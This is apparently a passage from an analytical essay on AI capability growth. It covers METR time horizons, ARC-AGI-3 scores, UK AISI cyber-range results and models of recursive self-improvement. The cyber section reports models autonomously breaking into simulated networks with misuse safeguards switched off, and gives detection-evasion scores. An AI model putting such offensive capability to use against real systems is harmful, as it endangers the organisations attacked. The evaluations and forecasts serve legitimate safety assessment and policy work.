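METR's own results also depart from the formula. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Independent errors would also make success fall more steeply with length, giving GPT-5 a 6% chance on tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, whereas METR's fitted curve gives about 24%.

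Many failures therefore seem to come from specific skills the agent lacks. Making fewer random mistakes would not fix those failures, but gaining one new skill might let the agent complete a whole group of tasks. This is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of a job that needs ten abilities at once.

Agents can also repair their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to errors. If an agent errs on 1% of steps, catching and fixing nine in ten of those errors raises its horizon from 69 steps to 693.

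### Exponential growth or something faster

For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fits METR's data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Some forecasters still expected faster growth. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes in August, a LessWrong contributor, tdko, called this strong evidence against the curve. That was reasonable at the time, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the scenario projected.

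A theoretical argument for faster growth is based on the fact that people also fail more often on longer tasks. If an agent's odds of success on a one-hour task are twice a person's, and this advantage shrinks by 20% each time the task length doubles, the agent stays ahead on tasks of up to about nine hours. If the advantage shrinks by 10% per doubling, it lasts up to 96 hours, and at 5% up to about 11,700 hours. If it doesn't shrink, the agent is ahead at every length. A horizon measured against human reliability can therefore become infinite on a particular date even though the agent improves gradually.

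A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* thinks that this roughly happened with Opus 4.5, whose success rate falls with task length about as slowly as people's does. They consider the trend in slopes too noisy to extrapolate by itself. The number in the title, about 840,000 years, illustrates how unstable such estimates are. The argument also assumes that the curve keeps its shape for tasks far longer than any METR has tested.

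### The predicted plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that the same data fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off. They fitted one to 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that growth had begun to slow on 6 June 2025.

Such a curve levels off at twice its height at that turning point. The best model in April 2025 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and the best in July had one of 1 hour 50 minutes, so the plateau should be at three to four hours. Horizons did not level off there. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, which METR had published seven weeks before the paper's date, and even the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is above five hours.

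Ge and colleagues' method made an early plateau likely because it minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the horizon's logarithm. A 10% error on GPT-5 is then 14 minutes, while a tenfold overestimate for an early model with a three-second horizon is less than half a minute, so the last few points largely decide the shape of the curve. METR also points out that a sigmoid looks exponential in its early part, which makes its ceiling almost impossible to estimate. If the ceiling were twice as high and the turning point came one doubling time later, the early part of the curve would be the same.

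Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, which developers began to train for directly in 2024. In the model, the first curve passed its turning point in November 2024 and the second was due to pass its own in June 2026. They prove that a product of many such curves grows roughly exponentially until the last of them levels off. On this view, the trend has depended on a new method arriving whenever an old one ran out, and there is no guarantee that another will arrive. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say that they meant to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make one of their own.

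### Horizons on real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the chart's artificial tasks and its small, unrepresentative group of testers, and concludes that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for software, and that tools such as code interpreters may account for much of the recent gain. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

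Data from inside AI companies now give some idea of the difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula gives rough horizons for these figures if the midpoint of each range represents the whole range. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes in seven months, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at a fair number of short ones. The type of work matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

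In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares such data with estimates based on METR's chart. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes at Google. The chart-based estimates are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that the gap is widening. The rough calculation above supports this conclusion for 80% success, but at 50% success the horizon on real work has grown about as fast as METR's long-run trend.

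Part of the gap comes from measuring a task's length by how long it takes a person. A specialist who knows a project may finish in an hour what takes METR's testers ten, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside the company. That doesn't explain the full factor of 33, and Naam is right that a horizon of many hours on METR's tasks is a poor guide to what an agent can do unsupervised in an office.

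### Indices that combine many tests

Any test has a maximum score, so progress on it must eventually level off. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* finds that the best attainable scores on six tests follow S-shaped curves as training compute grows. On four of the tests, the curve stayed about the same from one generation of models to the next, but in mathematics later models kept scoring higher with the same compute.

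An index avoids the ceiling by joining many tests together. The research group Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues. As hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains, the method comes from the statistics of school examinations and can compare models that never took the same test. In its usual form, the expected score of a model with ability C on a test of difficulty D is

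score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. If two tests have the same a, going from 95% to 98% on the easy one raises C by as much as going from 5% to 12% on the hard one. The ability score has no natural unit, so a straight line on the index does not mean that AI gains the same amount of intelligence each year. According to Naam, five points on the index have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so steady growth on one is exponential growth on the other. A combined score can also hide a leap on a single test.

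Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes internal tests. METR examined the company's data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's help with research explains most of the acceleration. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of the finding.

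The acceleration could be a change of slope, a single jump or both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview could fit the public models alone, but cannot account for the unreleased models that came later. Another LessWrong contributor, dprkay, redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Marcus says Mythos was not far above the trend on Epoch's broader index.

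### Whether any release was a discontinuity

Even if a single release had caused all of the acceleration on Anthropic's index, the discontinuity would be small compared with those AI Impacts counted, which were all jumps of ten years or more. A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate puts the index about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend. Across the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, the lead ranges from six to 22 months.

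On METR's measure, Opus 4.6 is the best candidate for a sudden jump. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a time horizon about two and a half times as long. At one doubling every seven months, that increase would take a little over nine months, so Opus 4.6 was about seven months ahead of the trend. It would be two years ahead at the top of its confidence interval and slightly behind at the bottom. Mythos may have gone further, but METR's tasks were too short to measure how much further.

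No release since 2023 therefore comes close to a ten-year discontinuity on any of these measures. But the trend is so steep that a far smaller jump would be enough to surprise people. With a doubling every seven months, a model one year ahead of the trend would have 3.3 times the expected horizon, and a model ten years ahead would have about 145,000 times. If the expected horizon were five hours, the model ten years ahead could complete tasks that take a person about 360 years of full-time work. No set of timed tasks could measure a jump of that size.

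## Two tests of 2026 that went from near zero to near complete

A time horizon averages over many tasks, so a sudden gain on one kind of task barely changes it. Scores on a single test can rise much faster. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and by September one model had scored 99.9%. On Zero Energy, a simulated company network, an OpenAI model from July failed every attempt to break in, and one from September succeeded in every run it finished.

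### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which makes general knowledge much less useful.

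A model gets more credit for finishing a level in fewer actions. If a typical successful person needed h actions and the model needed a, its score for the level is

(h/a)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. One that takes five times as many gets 4%, and the test stops it there. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of a total of 15, so a model that completes only the first two levels can get at most 3/15, or 20%.

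The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level on their first attempt. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

### Scores from March to November

The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, keeps most of the games secret and tests commercial models on 55 of the secret ones. In its standard setup, every company's model plays through the same simple software. The July scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November score. The last column is a rough estimate of how likely a model was to work out each level, assuming that each game has five equally hard levels and that a model plays as efficiently as a person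 on any level it completes.

| Date in 2026 | Best score on the standard setup | Model | Implied chance of working out each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% |
| 1 June | 1.5% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% |
| 9 July | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |
| 24 July | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 70% |
| 2 September | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra | 88% |
| November | 79% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 94% |

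The scoring hid some early progress, because a model that cannot get past the first level or two scores almost nothing, even if it has improved at them. Between March and June, the score rose by only one percentage point while the implied chance per level more than doubled. But the implied chance also rose from 16% to 88% in three months, so the scoring explains only part of the jump.

Recordings of the games also show that models scoring near zero had partial ability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out how that could help them win. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level with a mistaken theory of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second, where the theory no longer worked.

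The official record also makes the July rise look steeper than it was. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Fable-class models had reached about 20%, so Opus 5 improved on the best existing model by about ten points, not 22. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the prompt changed before the June test, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable.

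### The part played by setup and cost

In July OpenAI found that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble came from the standard setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model could no longer see its earliest moves. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

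ARC Prize defended the standard setup as the fairest way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since reported results from both kinds of setup. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, at $18,817. It scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with the lowest reasoning setting, "none".

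The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the widely repeated comparison of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra mixes the two setups. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The November results also depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, far above its 79% on the standard setup, so the higher figure presumably comes from an adapted setup.

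The rise did not simply come from more spending. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run was also its best, while a run with little reasoning cost $38,166 and scored 17.5%. The 99.9% run still cost far more than human testers did, at about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Models already had some of the necessary ability in March, but people had to supply the rest. Quimby reports in *ARC-AGI V3 Explained* that software built for the purpose by the company Symbolica scored 36% on the public games at launch. Researchers at Duke University built a system that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, though the model still scored zero on another. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent using GPT-5.6 had won all 183 public levels by August. The public games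 are easier than the secret ones, and developers can study them in advance, so these results are weak evidence of how a model copes with a new game. They do suggest that memory and organisation were holding the models back, much as Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that one weak ability might.

### Training on similar games

Opus 5 was the first leading Anthropic model whose developers could have seen the ARC-AGI-3 format before finishing the model, so its training may have included similar puzzles. The Decoder compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Its output described the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in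 a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of this type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize answered that one bad result could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less. A real gain in general puzzle-solving probably accounts for part of the rise, and practice on similar games for the rest. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed.

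ARC Prize believes that leading models had trained, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model correctly named the colours that the numbers stand for in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test. ARC Prize therefore made the secret games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. This makes training on imitations of the public games less useful, though it may still help.

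### ARC-AGI-2 and the pace of the rise

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, consists of puzzles rather than games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November. Models took about nine months from the test's release to pass 30% and 15 months to get close to 90%. On ARC-AGI-3, they passed 30% in four months and 60% in less than six.

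A high score on ARC-AGI-2 did not guarantee a high score on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.8 solved 72% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Later in the year, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The setups may have differed, but a gap that wide suggests that the games in ARC-AGI-3 require something that the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 do not measure.

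The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to call a discontinuity, because the test was too new to have much of a trend. The odds, meaning the score divided by what is left to gain, tripled between March and June, from 0.005 to 0.015. At that rate, they would have reached GPT-6 Astra's 1.7 in about March 2027, so the model was around six months ahead of the trend. This is a rough estimate that rests on two scores close to zero, and it could easily be wrong by several months. Even so, the lead is far smaller than a ten-year discontinuity.

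### What ARC Prize expected, and gains elsewhere

Before launch, ARC Prize's main forecast was that a model which solved a game would still need many more actions than a person. But on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people once they understand it. That pattern would make scores rise abruptly game by game. ARC Prize also expected that the best ideas from outside software would end up in the companies' own products, and the success of the adapted setup fits that expectation fairly well.

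ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, though it doesn't consider the model to be AGI. The model also did well far outside puzzle games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But *GPT-6 Astra*, an assessment by the Italian consultancy noze, ranks the model last among those compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and third on an index of coding agents.

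### The UK's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on their own by having them try to break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and requires 32 steps. Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system and requires seven. Zero Energy represents a company with sensitive research and much stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in.

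| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
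| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

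The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection but no people watching it, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that one important security feature was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login details. The error made the network easier to break into than its designers had planned, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, it doesn't explain why that model failed and the newer ones succeeded.

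AISI still regards the results as a lower limit, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called them a significant step up, but warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

### Partial progress on The Last Ones

The average number of steps completed rose more smoothly than the pass rate. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of AISI's research, describes a sixfold improvement over the 18 months to February 2026. By then, Opus 4.6 was completing about 16 of the 32 steps on average. AISI found in April that Mythos Preview averaged 22, an increase of only 38%, while the pass rate went from zero to 30%. A sixfold rise in 18 months is one doubling every seven months, and at that pace, going from 16 steps to 22 would take a little over three months. It took about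 two, so Mythos was roughly a month ahead of the trend by this measure.

The number of steps cannot exceed 32, so the average may understate progress near the top. If the first failure ended an attempt and all the steps were equally hard, an average of 16 would imply a 95.3% chance of passing each step, and an average of 22 would imply 97.6%. The chance of failing at a step would therefore have roughly halved, a larger gain than the rise from 16 to 22 suggests.

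On the same assumption, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 21% of its attempts and Mythos about 46%. Opus 4.6 finished none and Mythos finished 30%. With ten attempts each, luck could explain the shortfall, but so could a few unusually hard steps later in the test. Getting past one such step can take a model from never finishing to finishing often.

For Zero Energy, the nearest equivalent is the same OpenAI models' scores on other security tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100% of individual network-attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94%. The figures were 100% and 85% for finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52% and 51% for avoiding detection. The programmer Simon Willison lists scores of 42.4% and 30.3% on ExploitGym, a harder test of exploiting flaws. These differences are all smaller than the difference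 between complete failure and complete success. An attack with many stages magnifies such differences, just as all-or-nothing scoring does.

The gain in hacking ability was therefore broad but uneven. In Irregular's own tests, GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks such gains are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and independence.

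### Forecasts that were too slow

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the prediction was wrong by at least four months. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

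AISI had also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months at 80% reliability, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that by December, AISI had been revising its forecasts upward all year and progress had still exceeded them. This suggests a faster trend, but the Zero Energy test can't be used to measure one because AISI has reported its results for only three models, all from one company.

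### How saturation makes progress look sudden

Test designers usually write tests that current models fail, and replace them once models pass. Each new test therefore starts near zero and becomes useless near 100%. It covers a limited range of difficulty, which a fast-improving field can cross in a few months. A series of such tests will show one leap after another even if ability grows steadily. This is why ARC Prize is already considering a successor to ARC-AGI-3, only months after its release.

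A ceiling also hides later gains. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the typical time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the typical cost from $429 to $168. The pass rate alone shows an enormous improvement between July and September, then none. Likewise, a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 cannot show how much better than people a model has become. The number of actions taken is more informative, but it applies only to short puzzles with fixed rules.

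There is also a selection effect, because tests attract attention when their scores leap. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploiting software flaws, but noze reports that it scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

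## AI systems that do AI research

Models' ability to do AI research matters more for takeoff than the skills tested by puzzle games and simulated networks, because it could set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965. Researchers now call this process, in which AI builds better AI, recursive self-improvement. AI companies already use models in much of their research. According to CSET, some observers see this as a step towards full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Which view is right depends largely on whether each improvement speeds up or slows down the next.

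### A feedback model with fixed compute

Suppose that AI systems do all of a company's research, and that the company has a fixed stock of computer chips. Its research capacity is the amount of AI labour those chips can supply, and better software lets the same chips supply more. If E is all the research effort so far, let

capacity = E^r

The exponent r, known as the returns to research effort, reflects the balance between a growing workforce and ideas that get harder to find. To double its capacity, the company has to multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). But it now works twice as fast as it did during the last doubling, so the next one takes

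2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, and with r = 1.3 it takes 0.85 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 6 weeks | 2.7 years |

The threshold is at r = 1, like the threshold at k = 1 in a chain reaction. Capacity grows continuously on both sides, but progress keeps slowing down if r is below 1 and keeps speeding up if r is above 1. With r = 1.3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years. Nobody expects that to happen, because physical limits must eventually push r below 1.

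Crossing the threshold would not be noticeable in itself. Ten doublings take 64 months if r is 0.98 and 57 months if r is 1.02, a difference that would be hard to detect for years.

Holding compute fixed also leaves out two hardware feedback loops that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. Both are slower than the software loop, since chip factories take years to build.

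### Capability and efficiency

The simple model treats the quantity and quality of researchers as interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can perform) and efficiency (the research output per unit of compute on those tasks). With compute and human staff fixed, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

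If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. The company can move all its human researchers to those tasks, but even with unlimited AI labour on the others, its output cannot exceed

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people would produce alone. Here a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 as the central value and 0, which allows no substitution at all, as the lowest.

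| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up if σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |

If only capability improves, the company spreads the same compute over more tasks and gains no additional AI labour.

Tadepalli turns each condition into a rate of return that must exceed 1. For efficiency, he estimates that the output of a unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, just above 1.

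He measures capability by METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise estimate.

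Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. One estimate that Tadepalli uses puts this growth at 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only the gains that do not depend on a model's size, puts it at about 9% a year.

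The capability estimate may be less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that horizons on METR's tests carry over to real research. OpenAI's records of its own researchers' tasks suggest that the 50% horizon on real work more than doubled between March and October 2026, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. In Tadepalli's formula, the first growth rate gives a return of about 3.0 and the second gives about 0.6, which is too low. Two dates are weak evidence of a trend, but the answer evidently depends on how reliable an AI has to be before a company can let it do a task unsupervised.

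### How much AI contributes now

Company figures show rapid automation of AI research and development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's reports that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

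If 26% is the automated share in Tadepalli's model, AI could have made research at most 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. METR found that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which is within that range. The comparison is loose, because AI also helps people with the other 74% of the work, and the index measures what models can do rather than how much research the company produces.

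*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the gains AI engineers report, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. METR's 80% time horizon doubles with about every five points, so each doubling would have to make research about twice as productive, but has been making it about 1.5 times as productive. By this estimate, acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that AI's effect on research productivity is getting stronger.

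### Choosing experiments

Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill often called research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. The model proposes experiments in words, and the same coding agent runs every participant's experiments on a single graphics chip. Each of the eight tasks, such as choosing training data or finetuning a model, allows 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

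A model's compute multiplier is the number of hours an expert needs to reach a result divided by the number the model needs. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs ten, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

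The quality of the final results has not accelerated in this way and has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. At these rates, a model's compute efficiency increases tenfold in ten months, but the quality of its final result increases only 1.6-fold. Models have become much quicker at matching an expert, but how far they surpass the expert has not improved as much.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Most tuned or combined published methods, some modified one, and none contained a new invention. None of the experts' submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. AI had a clearer weakness in judging results. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

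The tasks are also tidier than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method for four of them, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The test does not measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

### The warning of September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026, is mainly a warning to governments. Its more than 20 authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and argue that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible.

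The size of the potential workforce is central to the case that AI systems doing AI research could cause a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day. If expert-level models need no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

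Chan and colleagues then consider whether such a workforce would overcome diminishing returns. Studies of three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the estimates are uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1.

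They want governments to require companies to report how far they have automated their research, to develop ways of limiting its pace, and to prepare emergency plans. They think the productivity gains from AI have not reached the threshold needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

### The sceptical case

A day earlier, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) had argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology. But he thinks that high levels of automation bring sharply diminishing returns, and that real research is much harder than the tests suggest.

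Naam also argues that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. In Tadepalli's figures, for example, efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew 2.4-fold. If hiring had stopped, AI would have had to supply the same increase in labour to maintain the same rate of progress.

Compute for experiments may be the hardest constraint to remove. If 40% of a project's time were spent waiting for experiments to run, even researchers who think infinitely fast could complete it at most 2.5 times as fast, and millions of them would be competing for the same chips. Chan and colleagues concede that, based on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help, because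 they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

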